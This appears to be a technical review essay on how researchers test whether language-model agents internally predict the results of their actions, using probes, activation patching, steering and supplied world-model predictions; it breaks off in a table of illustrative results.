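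The probe may also rely on superficial signs of difficulty, such as long numbers. It had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.96 within each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels, so it does more than recognise the level. But each level contains all 15 kinds of task, so a probe could learn which kinds a model usually fails. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out surface cues. When they applied one of the probes to six sets of search questions without retraining it, its AUC fell to between 0.68 and 0.80.

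A model can judge correctly whether it needs a tool and still not act on that judgement. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* used a stricter label, which counts a model as needing a tool if it fails at least once in ten attempts without one. Four models' decisions about whether to call a tool disagreed with this label on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions.

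The researchers trained one probe to detect whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The two directions were nearly orthogonal in the late layers at the prompt's final token, where the activations determine the first token of the response. Shifting the activations along one direction would therefore hardly change the other probe's output.

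This geometry is weaker evidence of separation than it may seem. Two randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, and if two features usually occur together, probes with orthogonal weights can still agree on almost every prompt. The models' behaviour is stronger evidence. In the two models that the researchers traced in detail, most of the disagreements arose when the probe had correctly read from the activations whether a tool was needed, but the model acted otherwise. When software used the probe's reading to force or block calls, Qwen3-8B's rate of disagreement on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

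### Keeping the action fixed

None of these probes had to predict a tool's output. A researcher can test for such a prediction by keeping the action the same and changing only how the environment would respond to it. In their planning puzzles, Emami and colleagues instead compared different actions from the same position.

An experiment by Wu and colleagues partly separates predicted results from planned actions. They left a request unchanged but deleted the tool it called for from the list in the prompt, then used the model's activations to predict which tool it would choose instead. They compared predictions from activations recorded with and without the deletion. At the last layer, only one of the two predictions was right in 21 cases, and in 18 of those it was the one from activations recorded after the deletion. The activations therefore respond to facts about the environment that appear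 in the prompt. But the model's action changed too, so the result is still evidence about planning.

In a stricter version, the user could tell an agent to run `python report.py` and describe what happens, so the agent should make the same call whatever result it expects. Earlier in the history, the agent has read the script, which opens a data file, and listed the folder's contents. The researcher varies the data file's name in both the script and the listing.

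| File the script opens | File in the folder | Result of the command |
|---|---|---|
| `data.csv` | `data.csv` | Success |
| `data.csv` | `sales.csv` | Error |
| `sales.csv` | `data.csv` | Error |
| `sales.csv` | `sales.csv` | Success |

A probe could tell the first two rows apart by the name of the file in the folder, so those rows alone wouldn't be enough. Across all four rows, each name appears equally often with success and with an error, so the result can't be predicted from either name alone. The researcher would record activations before the call begins and test the probe on file names that weren't in its training data.

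A successful probe might still be detecting only that two names differ. To check this, the researcher could have the user ask for `wc -l report.py` instead, which counts the lines in the script and works whether or not the data file exists. If the probe still indicated an error whenever the names differed, it would be detecting the mismatch. An error indication only before `python report.py` would be much better evidence that the activations encode the result of the command.

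The agent may also be less likely to make the call when the file is missing, and a probe could detect that difference instead of a predicted result. The researcher should therefore keep only the sets of four in which the model gives the call a similar probability every time. If the probe failed on these sets, the reason might be that an agent with direct instructions has little need to work out the result in advance. If it succeeded, that would show that the activations contain a prediction of the result, but not that the prediction guides the agent's choices, because the selection removes the cases in which expecting an error made the agent do something else.

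## Changing the internal state to see whether the action changes

Suppose a probe passes the test with the renamed data files, and the researcher then lets the agent choose its own commands. The agent runs `report.py` when the probe indicates success and looks for the missing file when the probe indicates an error. The agent may look for the file because it expects an error, or because it has learned to look for any file that a script names but that is missing from the listing it has read. In the second case, the file's absence from the listing would cause both the prediction and the search, and the prediction would have no effect on what the agent does.

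To find out whether the prediction guides the agent, a researcher has to change only the prediction and see whether the choice changes. Here that means making the model expect an error while the listing still shows the file, or expect success while the file is missing. The closest experiments instead alter something related, such as the agent's position in a maze, the move it prefers, or a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

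### How to edit a run

Activation patching takes the new activations from a second run, called the donor. Ideally the two runs differ in only one respect, such as whether the data file exists, so that the patch carries only that difference and whatever the model has computed from it. As a control, the researcher also patches between runs in which the same action is appropriate. If the action changes in this case, the patch is probably damaging the computation.

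It also matters whether the agent switches to the donor's action or just to a different one. If an edit only made the agent choose at random among four moves, it would still choose the donor's move about a quarter of the time.

Steering needs only one run, in which the researcher replaces the activation vector h with h + αv, where v is a direction of length 1 and α sets the size of the change. The usual control is to add a random vector of the same size. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), for example, steering Qwen2-7B along a direction associated with correct answers changed its results on 617 questions by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction.

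Two changes of equal size to a model's internal state can disturb the model by different amounts. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) therefore adjust the strength of each change until all of them have the same side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences.

A researcher can also edit the agent's written reasoning by inserting a sentence or substituting reasoning from another run. The control for an inserted sentence is a neutral sentence of similar form. Text edits usually have strong effects, but it can be hard to tell what they changed. For example, the sentence "the correct move is left" recommends an action but may not change what the agent expects that action to do.

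### The belief–action gap

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used all of these edits on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The agent moved through a 9×9 text grid, where it had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned, and chose left, right, up or down. If it tried to move into a wall, it stayed where it was. The main data came from 200 runs with 3,194 decisions.

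Before making any edits, Okcu and colleagues measured how far the agent's moves departed from the information in its activations. They trained probes to estimate its belief about the current state, which consists of its position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. They then inferred how much the agent values each state from the moves it tends to make. The belief–action gap is the expected value that the agent gives up by not choosing the best move under that belief:

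gap = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

Here a is the agent's move, T(s, a) is the state the move leads to from s, and g is the inferred value of that state. E is the average over the states the agent might be in, weighted by the belief.

For example, suppose the belief gives a probability of 0.8 to state A and 0.2 to state B. Going left is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, and going right is worth 0 in A and 1 in B. Going left has an expected value of 0.8 and going right has 0.2, so if the agent goes right, the gap is 0.6.

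Going left is the better move, but its expected reward is only 0.8 because the agent might be in state B. An agent that knew the state could always get 1, so the value of perfect information is 0.2. The agent that went right has an expected regret of 0.8, which is its total shortfall from what it could have had with full knowledge.

The table gives the averages over all 3,194 decisions. For the "before" column, the researchers made the model choose a move without any reasoning.

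| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the agent's moves more consistent with its information, even though the probes read its state less precisely afterwards. But the loss of precision could itself reduce the gap. If the belief in the example were 0.5 for each state, both moves would have an expected value of 0.5, so the gap would be zero whichever move the agent chose. The value of perfect information would rise to 0.5. In states the probe hadn't been trained on, the share of positions it identified exactly fell from 34.8% to 13.1% after reasoning, while the expected regret fell only slightly, from 0.700 to 0.670.

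The inferred values are also rough. In states outside their training data, they predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, so a large gap could mean that the researchers misjudged what the agent was trying to reach.

The main limitation for studying anticipation is that the formula uses the true rules of the grid to calculate where each move leads and doesn't measure where the model expects to end up. An agent that knew its position but wrongly expected to move through a wall would show a gap, even though its choice was consistent with its own prediction.

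### Moving into a wall it reports

Okcu and colleagues also questioned the model about its surroundings and about what each move would do. For each of the four directions, they asked whether the move would hit a wall, whether the agent would have the key afterwards, whether the door would be open, and which cell the agent would end up in. But the published accuracy figures cover only the questions about the current state of the grid. In 33 states taken from failures, the model answered 93.9% of the questions about neighbouring walls correctly, and 97.0% when the researchers took the most common of ten answers.

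The agent chose to move into a wall in three of a set of 13 decisions, most of which were failures. The researchers showed the model the same grid again, with varying amounts of its original reasoning but without its final choice. In all three cases, it correctly reported that the direction it had chosen was blocked.

When the model says, when asked, that a direction is blocked, it comes close to predicting that a move that way will leave the agent where it is. The model could therefore give the information it needed to avoid the mistake and still made the move. But three cases picked from failures can't show how often this happens, and the model may have checked for the wall only because someone asked.

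In a more systematic test, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and made it choose a move immediately. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. For 46 decisions, the researchers also asked the model about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door as the reasoning progressed. The preferred move changed 682 times in these decisions, but an answer switched between right and wrong on only 14 of those occasions. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct.

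The agent therefore often switched to a worse move without losing track of its immediate surroundings. Its prediction of where a route would lead may still have changed, but these six questions wouldn't detect that.

### Editing the grid agent's reasoning

Editing the text easily changed the agent's choice. When Okcu and colleagues combined the grid from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move supported by the reasoning from the other decision, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen for that grid.

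In a second experiment, the researchers inserted a sentence claiming that the agent had looked at the grid again and that the correct move was its second choice. The table shows how often the agent's preference switched to that move. The rows are ordered by how strongly the model already favoured the move it would eventually make.

| Probability of the eventual move | Switched to the inserted move |
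|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preference only 9.6% of the time, so the content of the inserted sentence mattered. But the sentence that did name a move only recommended it. A prediction such as "moving right would hit a wall" would come closer to testing anticipation, and other researchers have given agents predictions of this kind.

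Changing the activations for the last 12 tokens of the reasoning written so far had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing only a small part of the activations with the corresponding part from a donor never produced the donor's move. Replacing all the activations for those tokens changed the move in 25.0% of pairs and produced the donor's move in 20.8%.

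If those changes had been random, about a third of them, or 8.3% of all pairs, would have produced the donor's move. The window therefore seems to carry some information about the choice. But the evidence is weak because the percentages are consistent with as few as 24 pairs. Skipping one part of a layer, which isn't meant to produce any particular move, also changed the move in up to 29.2% of cases.

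Such an edit might fail even if the agent uses the information. The median reasoning trace had 1,480 tokens, so at the end of a typical trace the edit would leave more than 99% of the reasoning untouched. The model could still read the grid and its earlier arguments for the original move. The researchers also chose this window because a readout could predict how firmly the model had settled on a move, which is different from predicting which move it had settled on. They rightly say that their failed edits don't show that the information is unused.

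### Replacing the agent's view of the grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model in similar grids without a key or door. Their patching experiment used pairs of 7×7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. The two grids in a pair had no best move in common, and the agent chose a best move in both before any patching. A successful patch should therefore change the move, and if the move doesn't change, poor navigation can't explain why.

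The researchers patched the activations at the tokens for the whole grid, the tokens for the changed cells, and the boundaries just before and after the reasoning. Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts across three layers. Patching all the layers at once always changed it when the patch covered the grid or the token immediately before the move. In 144 control attempts where the two runs called for the same move, the move never changed, so patching didn't simply disrupt the model.

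The success of all-layer patching shows that information about the state of the grid affects the move, but it hardly narrows down what that information is. When every layer at the grid's tokens contains activations from the other grid, everything the model computes afterwards draws on that grid. This has much the same effect as changing the grid in the prompt, which would lead any competent agent to choose a different move.

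Patching every layer at the token just before the move is even less informative. The final layer at that token determines the next token's probabilities, so the patch can copy the donor's choice directly, whether the donor had predicted the result of each move or had only learned which way to go when the goal is on the left.

To isolate a predicted result, the researchers would need two runs in which the agent has the same position and goal but expects the same move to have different effects. For instance, the instructions could describe a marked cell as slippery in one run and safe in the other. Even then, patching all the layers would copy the instruction along with any prediction the model had drawn from it.

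Arghal and colleagues interpret the failure of single-layer patches as a sign that the information is spread across layers. Another possible explanation is that adding a single direction to the activations is a poor way to alter information that a linear probe can barely read. On 11×11 grids, a small neural network identified the contents of 75.7% of the cells from the activations, but a linear probe identified only 39.1%.

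### An error signal in mathematical reasoning

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for an internal sign that a model's solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, a linear probe distinguished wrong solutions from correct ones with an AUC of 0.95 on 200 new problems. After only the first reasoning step, its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a text classifier. They then tried four ways of using this signal to improve the answers. All four failed, so they concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

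The four attempts don't all test whether the model uses the signal:

- **Steering.** The researchers subtracted the probe's direction from the activations. In the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by at most 3 points and fell by 6 at the strongest setting. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the largest gain was 4 points.
- **Selecting an answer.** The probe chose the most promising of 12 solutions. For the smaller model, its choices were right 62% of the time, compared with 75% for the most common answer. This happens outside the model, so it only tests how good the probe is at comparing attempts at the same problem.
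- **Asking for a revision.** When the model revised all its answers, accuracy fell by 3 points. Asking it to revise only the wrong ones raised accuracy by just 1 point. This tests whether the model can correct its mistakes when asked.
- **Patching.** The researchers put activations from a correct solution into a new attempt. In the smaller model, accuracy fell from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of the two sets of activations reduced it to zero.

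The steering experiment is the most direct test of whether the model uses the signal, but its success shouldn't be judged by higher accuracy. If an internal warning led a model to recheck its work, removing the warning would cause more errors. Steering at moderate strengths had only a modest effect, which suggests that the model relies little on this particular direction, although it may hold the same information elsewhere.

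The patching result looks dramatic but is hard to interpret. Two solutions to the same problem use different words, so activations at the same position may come from different stages of the argument. Mixing them could ruin the output even if the signal has a causal role. The researchers could have tested for this by patching between two correct solutions, as Arghal and colleagues did with runs that called for the same move.

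One result also goes against the conclusion. Subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems it only sometimes solved. These percentages are consistent with a test of 15 problems, so the gain would be two problems, which is too small to be strong evidence.

Other attempts to steer models towards correct answers have had mixed results. In all six models tested in *The Confidence Manifold*, steering had an effect at least 4 points larger than that of a random direction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction, and none consistently raised success on new questions. Its tests were small, with only 12 tasks for one method.

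Yuan and colleagues studied errors in reasoning, such as mistakes in algebra, rather than observations from an environment. A coding agent could reason correctly and still expect a test to fail because it plans to run the test before fixing the bug.

### Steering a web agent away from invented elements

Steering worked much better in the web agent that names elements missing from the page. Aghzal and colleagues took a direction from a probe at the point where the model begins to specify its target element, and pushed the activations towards the "valid" side. At the best setting, this corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. The percentages are consistent with a test of 41 invented actions. At twice that strength, steering corrected none of the invented actions and spoiled 97% of the valid ones.

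The same kind of change to the internal state at the end of the prompt corrected at most 41.5% of errors. An earlier probe could predict the error from that position, but the model's choice could evidently still change after it had started writing.

The direction also depended on how the prompt listed the available actions. The original list was in a data format called JSON. When the researchers replaced it with a numbered list, the same push corrected only 58% of the invented actions. They conclude that the direction combines information about invented actions with information about the format.

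The success of steering also doesn't show that the agent expected an error. Steering may have encouraged the model to copy an element from the list without changing what it expected the website to do. The most common kind of invented action named something plausible, such as a search box, which suggests that the model had settled on a general strategy and ignored the page. If the model expected a search box to be there, it would also have expected its action to work.

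Finding the parts of the model responsible for the error was much harder. Aghzal and colleagues strengthened or weakened groups of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Their best combination corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. Steering could correct most of them, so the activations did influence the actions, even though these edits mostly failed.

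The study also shows why patching is difficult in realistic agents. Valid and invented actions usually occur on different websites, during different tasks and after different histories, so they don't form matched pairs. The researchers tried to create pairs by deleting the agent's valid choice from the list, but the agent then invented an element in only 38% of cases. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time, and the two runs were often on quite different pages.

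Even a precise edit can fail to change the action if the agent has the same information elsewhere. When the researchers corrupted the list of actions on valid steps, the agent often kept its choice if it had used the same element before, because it could recover the element's name from its history.

### What a failed edit means

A failed edit could mean that the agent doesn't use the information a probe has found. This happened in Ma and Rui's work on rhymes, in which most models didn't use the information at the place where a probe could read the coming rhyme. The three moves into walls also fit this interpretation.

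Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a similar disconnect between beliefs and actions in games against opponents with hidden strategies. A belief about what an opponent will do is close to a predicted result, since the opponent's move helps determine the payoff. Probes recovered such beliefs from three models, but steering the activations towards particular beliefs changed the models' actions only weakly, and less than writing beliefs in the prompt did. According to the paper, acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games.

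Alternatively, the agent may use the information, but the edit changed the wrong thing. A direction that is excellent for reading a property can be poor for changing it. Suppose one entry of an activation vector contains the expected result plus some noise, and another entry contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the noise. Steering along the probe's direction would raise the first entry but also lower the second, whereas an effective edit would change only the first.

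Sadeghi and Becker found this difference in practice when they compared a range of directions for reading and changing truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the best steering directions were closer to the difference between the two groups' average activations than the best probe was. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that strongly affect later computation. This improved the typical steering effect by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered the probes' median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

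These results make it risky to infer much from a failed push along a probe's direction. How much a failure should count depends on how often the push would work if the agent did use the information. Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% estimate that the agent uses the information. If the push would succeed 20% of the time when the agent uses it, and never otherwise, a failure lowers the estimate to 44%. With a 90% success rate instead of 20%, a failure lowers it to 9%.

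A positive control would help estimate that success rate. The researcher would use the same kind of edit, in the same model and at a similar place, to change something known to affect the action. Okcu and colleagues note that they had no such steering direction for gpt-oss-20b. Experiments that steer tool choice show that the general method can work in other models, but a direction for choosing a tool may be much easier to find than one for an expected result.

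Successful edits also need careful interpretation. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), strengthening the representation of a belief that the model hadn't chosen pushed its final decision towards that belief more often than chance. This is evidence that such representations can affect decisions. But the belief was one of the possible answers, so the edit may have promoted that answer directly, much as the inserted sentence promoted a move in the grid.

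For a more specific test, a researcher could use the data-file runs in which the agent always calls `python report.py` to find a direction that separates expected errors from expected successes. In new runs, the file would be present and the agent could either run the script or look at the folder again. If adding the direction made the agent check the folder more often, and a random direction with the same side effect didn't, then expecting an error probably influences its choice. Adding the direction shouldn't make the agent check the folder more often before `wc -l report.py`, which doesn't need the data file.

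Even if editing the internal state changes the action, the cause could be a general sense of trouble that makes the agent cautious. To show that the agent compares outcomes, the edit would have to make it expect an error from one available command but not another, and shift its choice from the first to the second.

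## Giving the agent a stated prediction before it chooses

That contrast is much easier to create in text. Before the agent edits the date library, a researcher can state in the prompt that changing the helper function will break the local test and that changing the calling code will leave both tests passing. If the agent then changes the calling code more often, the statements affected its choice, and if it also completes more tasks, they were useful.

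This test doesn't need access to activations, so it works on closed commercial models. Because the prediction comes from outside the agent, the test measures only what the agent does with a prediction it receives. Anything about the agent's own predictions has to be inferred from that.

### Who uses the prediction

In some systems, the agent reads the predictions before it decides. In *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), for instance, a world model describes the next few steps of a household task, and the agent's prompt includes an instruction to reflect on the description before acting.

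In other systems, the agent only proposes actions. A separate rule scores the predicted results and picks the action:

chosen action = the a that maximises V(h, a, ô(a))

Here ô(a) is the predicted observation for candidate action a, and V is a score for how well that result serves the task.

If a scoring rule improves the choices, the predictions must have contained something useful that the agent's own preferences didn't reflect. But this doesn't show that the agent can use a prediction, because it never reads one. If the agent reads the predictions and does better, it can evidently use what it reads, though that may include advice. *Imagine-then-Plan* prompts the world model for "a concise plan", which an agent could follow without forming any expectation about the results.

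### Early tests on web pages

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, ran two tests on 100 WebArena tasks that people had already completed. One was the two-candidate test that Mei and colleagues later adopted. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 54.75% on it, barely better than guessing. Chae and colleagues concluded that these models lacked a world model. That conclusion was probably too strong, since Mei and colleagues found that language models identify the immediate next state well.

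In the other test, the models had to pick the person's action from ten candidates. Their accuracy averaged 49% when they saw only the current page. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53% to 73% when it also saw the page each action would lead to. The paper reports improvements of up to 38%, which appears to be this 20-point gain divided by the original 53%.

The pages were real, so the gain shows the value of perfect predictions. Real pages also contain facts that no predictor could supply. For example, if a user wants an order number, a model can pick the "My orders" link because the number is on the resulting page. A predicted page could only show that a list of orders would appear.

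Chae and colleagues then built WMA, an agent that uses predictions in place of real pages. One model proposes several actions, a trained world model describes what each would change, and another model scores the descriptions. The scores determine which action the agent takes.

### One decision in WebDreamer

WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, works in a similar way but can use GPT-4o for every part of the process. In one example, an agent on a shopping site can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box. It makes the decision as follows:

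1. GPT-4o proposes several actions, then removes any that don't seem worth simulating.
2. For each remaining action, GPT-4o briefly describes what would change on the page. To look further ahead, it imagines a follow-up action and describes the result of that too.
3. GPT-4o rates each imagined sequence as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0).
4. The program averages the ratings over several simulations and executes the action with the highest average.

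"Electronics" has the highest score, 0.8. Three ratings of "complete" and two of "on track" would give that average. The agent then reads the real page and repeats the process.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on three benchmarks, with different models making the predictions.

| Predictor | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
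| Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |

GPT-4o's predictions raised success on all three, though the gain on Mind2Web-Live was only 5 of 104 tasks. When GPT-4o does every step, no other model supplies new information, so the gain suggests that GPT-4o can make useful predictions that it doesn't use when it acts without predicting first. But WebDreamer also considers more candidates and uses more computation per decision, which could raise success even if the predictions didn't help.

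Changing only the predictor helps to separate these explanations. Dreamer-7B, a version of Qwen2-VL-7B trained on 3.1 million examples of actions and the changes they caused on web pages, scored 4 to 5 points higher than the original on every benchmark. This suggests that the content of the predictions matters. But on Online-Mind2Web, the original Qwen model still produced a gain of 5 points, compared with 11 for GPT-4o, so part of the improvement may come from proposing and scoring several actions.

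Agents given predictions did best when they looked one step ahead. An agent that tried actions on the site itself scored higher on VisualWebArena, at 26.2%, but took about four times as long. It also had to reset the site to undo those actions, which is impossible on a real shopping site.

### Agents with an accurate simulator

WMA and WebDreamer use predictions in every decision. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents a simulator as an optional tool. At each turn, an agent could act for real or try an action in the simulator and read the result.

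The researchers tested nine models that can read images. In four interactive tasks, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling in, the simulator was a copy of the current environment, so its predictions were accurate. For four sets of questions about images, a video generator produced the imagined scenes.

On the image questions, five of the nine models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never used it. The models used it much more often in the interactive tasks. The table shows results for five models, averaged over the four interactive tasks.

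| Model | Runs that used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Access lowered the average for six of the nine models. The abstract reports losses of up to 5%, but Llama-4-Maverick's average fell by 8 percentage points. Success fell further when the researchers made every agent simulate before acting.

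Luck probably contributed to even the best single result. GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%, but it used the simulator in only 20% of games. The percentages fit a test of 64 games, which would mean 8 extra wins and 13 games with a simulation. To explain the whole gain, the simulator would have had to turn 8 of those 13 games from losses into wins.

Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15% of the predicted results. With GPT-4o's help, they sorted the cases in which the simulator helped or hurt, and traced the failures to what agents chose to simulate, how they interpreted the results, and how they acted on them. In the interactive tasks, agents mostly had trouble acting on the results, and got stuck in loops or kept revising their plans. In the image questions, vague requests produced ambiguous scenes, which misled the agents. Agents also tended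 to simulate only the option they already favoured, and a plausible result could then reinforce a wrong guess.

The set-up may also have caused some of the losses. In the published algorithm, a simulated action uses one of the agent's limited turns, as a real one does. An agent with 20 turns that simulated every action first could take only 10 real actions. Real and simulated results also go into the same history, where an agent could confuse them. The experiment shows that accurate predictions don't automatically help, but it doesn't separate the effect of using predictions poorly from the loss of turns from requesting them.

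Training may improve how agents use a simulator. In *WM-R1*, Han and Qian (2026) trained a phone-operating agent to request simulated screens while it reasons. Among successful attempts at the same task, those with fewer requests earned a higher reward. The original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 22.4% of tasks on the AndroidWorld benchmark. Using simulated results to select its actions raised this to 28.7%, and the trained agent reached 39.8%. The training also taught the agent how to do the tasks, so better use of predictions may explain only part of the gain from training.

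### Scoring predicted results in a household game

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, report clearer benefits. Their agent plays ALFWorld and proposes four actions at each step. A world model predicts the next observation for each distinct action, and a network called a critic estimates the agent's chance of succeeding from there. In a preliminary test, a rule executed the action with the highest estimate, and the agent itself was unchanged.

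| How the rule chose among the four proposals | Success |
|---|---|
| Most common proposal | 56.9% |
| Critic, with predictions from the untrained base model | 61.7% |
| Critic, with predictions from the trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic, with true observations | 70.4% |

The agent, world model and critic are all adapted from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Even without training as a world model, the base model's predictions raised success by almost 5 points. This suggests that the base model contained some knowledge about results that didn't affect the agent's choices. However, the critic also evaluates which results are good, so the gain may not come from prediction alone.

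The trained world model predicted the observation exactly 99.7% of the time when it followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of the time when an action revealed new objects, such as the contents of a closed drawer. When the researchers removed these new objects from the true observations, the success rate fell from 70.4% to 59.1%. Much of the benefit of seeing true results therefore came from discovering where things were, as in the example of the order number.

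Gao and colleagues' full method, WM-PPO, uses the predictions only during training. The world model predicts the results of the agent's proposed actions, including those it doesn't execute, and the critic scores them. Training then makes the better-scoring actions more likely. With similar amounts of real interaction, WM-PPO had a success rate of 87.5% in ALFWorld, compared with 63.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. In ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks, WM-PPO reached 52.9%, compared with 39.3%.

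After training, the agent acts without being given a prediction. It may have learned to anticipate results, or it may only have learned which actions tend to score well.

### Warning the agent about pitfalls

In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafts an action, and a separately trained Qwen3.5-27B model predicts the result. Claude receives the prediction and then keeps or changes its draft. The researchers varied how far ahead the Qwen model predicted. In the final version, Claude receives a prediction only when the Qwen model predicts a failure.

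| What Claude reads | ScienceWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| The next observation | 58.5% | 73.1% |
| Events up to the next subgoal | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| The rest of the task | 65.6% | 71.1% |
| Warnings only (final version) | 78.9% | 80.4% |

Reading the next observation helped Claude only slightly, although Claude then changed its draft at 20.1% of steps in ScienceWorld and 15.9% in WebArena-Lite. Claude may have already expected most of these observations, or one step may have been too short to reveal a problem.

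Of the predictions that changed Claude's draft, 76.8% warned of a failure, compared with 29.0% of those that didn't change it. In ScienceWorld, passing on only the warnings from the subgoal version kept most of that version's benefit, with a 65.2% success rate, and required fewer calls to Claude.

The final version works best but is the hardest to interpret, because some of the gain may come from advice rather than prediction. Its warnings describe both what will go wrong and how to avoid it, and reinforcement learning then rewarded the predictor for any wording that led Claude to succeed.

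When the researchers gave Claude a successful run from a similar task instead of predictions, its ScienceWorld score rose to 70.2%, higher than with any of the three kinds of forecast in the table. Claude evidently lacked knowledge of how ScienceWorld works, which either a forecast or an example run can provide.

### Looking things up before predicting

In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) use a simulator that is itself an agent. It can read the real system but can't change it. If an agent proposes to update a customer's record, the simulator looks up the record and any relevant rules, then predicts the response. When the response can be calculated from the data, the simulator can run Python code to produce it exactly.

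A simulator can need far fewer reads if it uses what it has already read to choose what to read next. Suppose a customer record points to one of ten accounts, the account to one of ten policies, and the policy to one of ten exceptions. A simulator that follows these links needs at most four reads. Li, Inan and colleagues prove a lower limit for a simulator that must choose all its reads in advance. If the answer has ten bits and the simulator may be wrong at most 10% of the time, it needs at least 800 reads.

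The agent treats each predicted response as real and uses it to choose its next action. Once it has planned several complete runs this way, the system rates them and selects one to execute.

In simulated customer service for a shop, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulator, the agent completed 66.7% of tasks when it planned one run and 89.5% when the system chose from 16 planned runs. With SIMIA, a simulator that doesn't look anything up, it completed 9.7% and 19.3%. Across all the settings tested, the new method beat SIMIA by an average of 40 percentage points. Better predictions led to better runs, but these comparisons are between simulators, so they don't show how well the agent would do without one.

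The current state doesn't show what other people are about to do. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested agents in Diplomacy, a board game in which several players give orders at once. Choosing between orders by their predicted results helped mainly when the predicting model had access to the other players' moves. Without them, the agent gained almost nothing, and its plans worked better in the simulation than in the game.

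### Interpreting a gain or its absence

If supplied predictions help an agent, it either lacked them or failed to use them. The source of the predictions can help show which. The agent could probably have formed them itself if the same model makes them from the same information, as GPT-4o does in WebDreamer. If the predictor has extra training or looks up new facts, the agent probably lacked the information.

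If supplied predictions don't improve an agent's choices, the agent may have already made the same predictions, it may have ignored the ones it was given, or those predictions may have been wrong. A researcher can check the predictions against real results and count how often the agent changes its drafted action after seeing them. Asking the agent for its own prediction first also helps, although the question may prompt a forecast it wouldn't otherwise make.

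A small average gain can also be the net result of large gains and large losses. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) tested a model on questions about spatial scenes, with and without imagined views from other positions. The model answered correctly without the views in 54% of cases, and the views helped in only 14%. On one benchmark, always supplying them raised accuracy from 62.0% to 66.6%, but supplying them only when they led to a correct answer would have given 75.3%. The views therefore changed about 13% of all answers from wrong to right and about 9% from right to wrong.

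### Deliberately false predictions

A researcher can test whether an agent depends on the content of a prediction by making the prediction false. In the date library example, the prompt would say that changing the helper function is safe and that changing the calling code will break the local test. The false prediction would have the same format and length as the true one, so the agent would have equally good reason to stop and reconsider. The table shows invented results for how often each of five agents chooses the better edit.

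| No prediction | True predictions | Swapped predictions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 20% | The agent follows what it reads |
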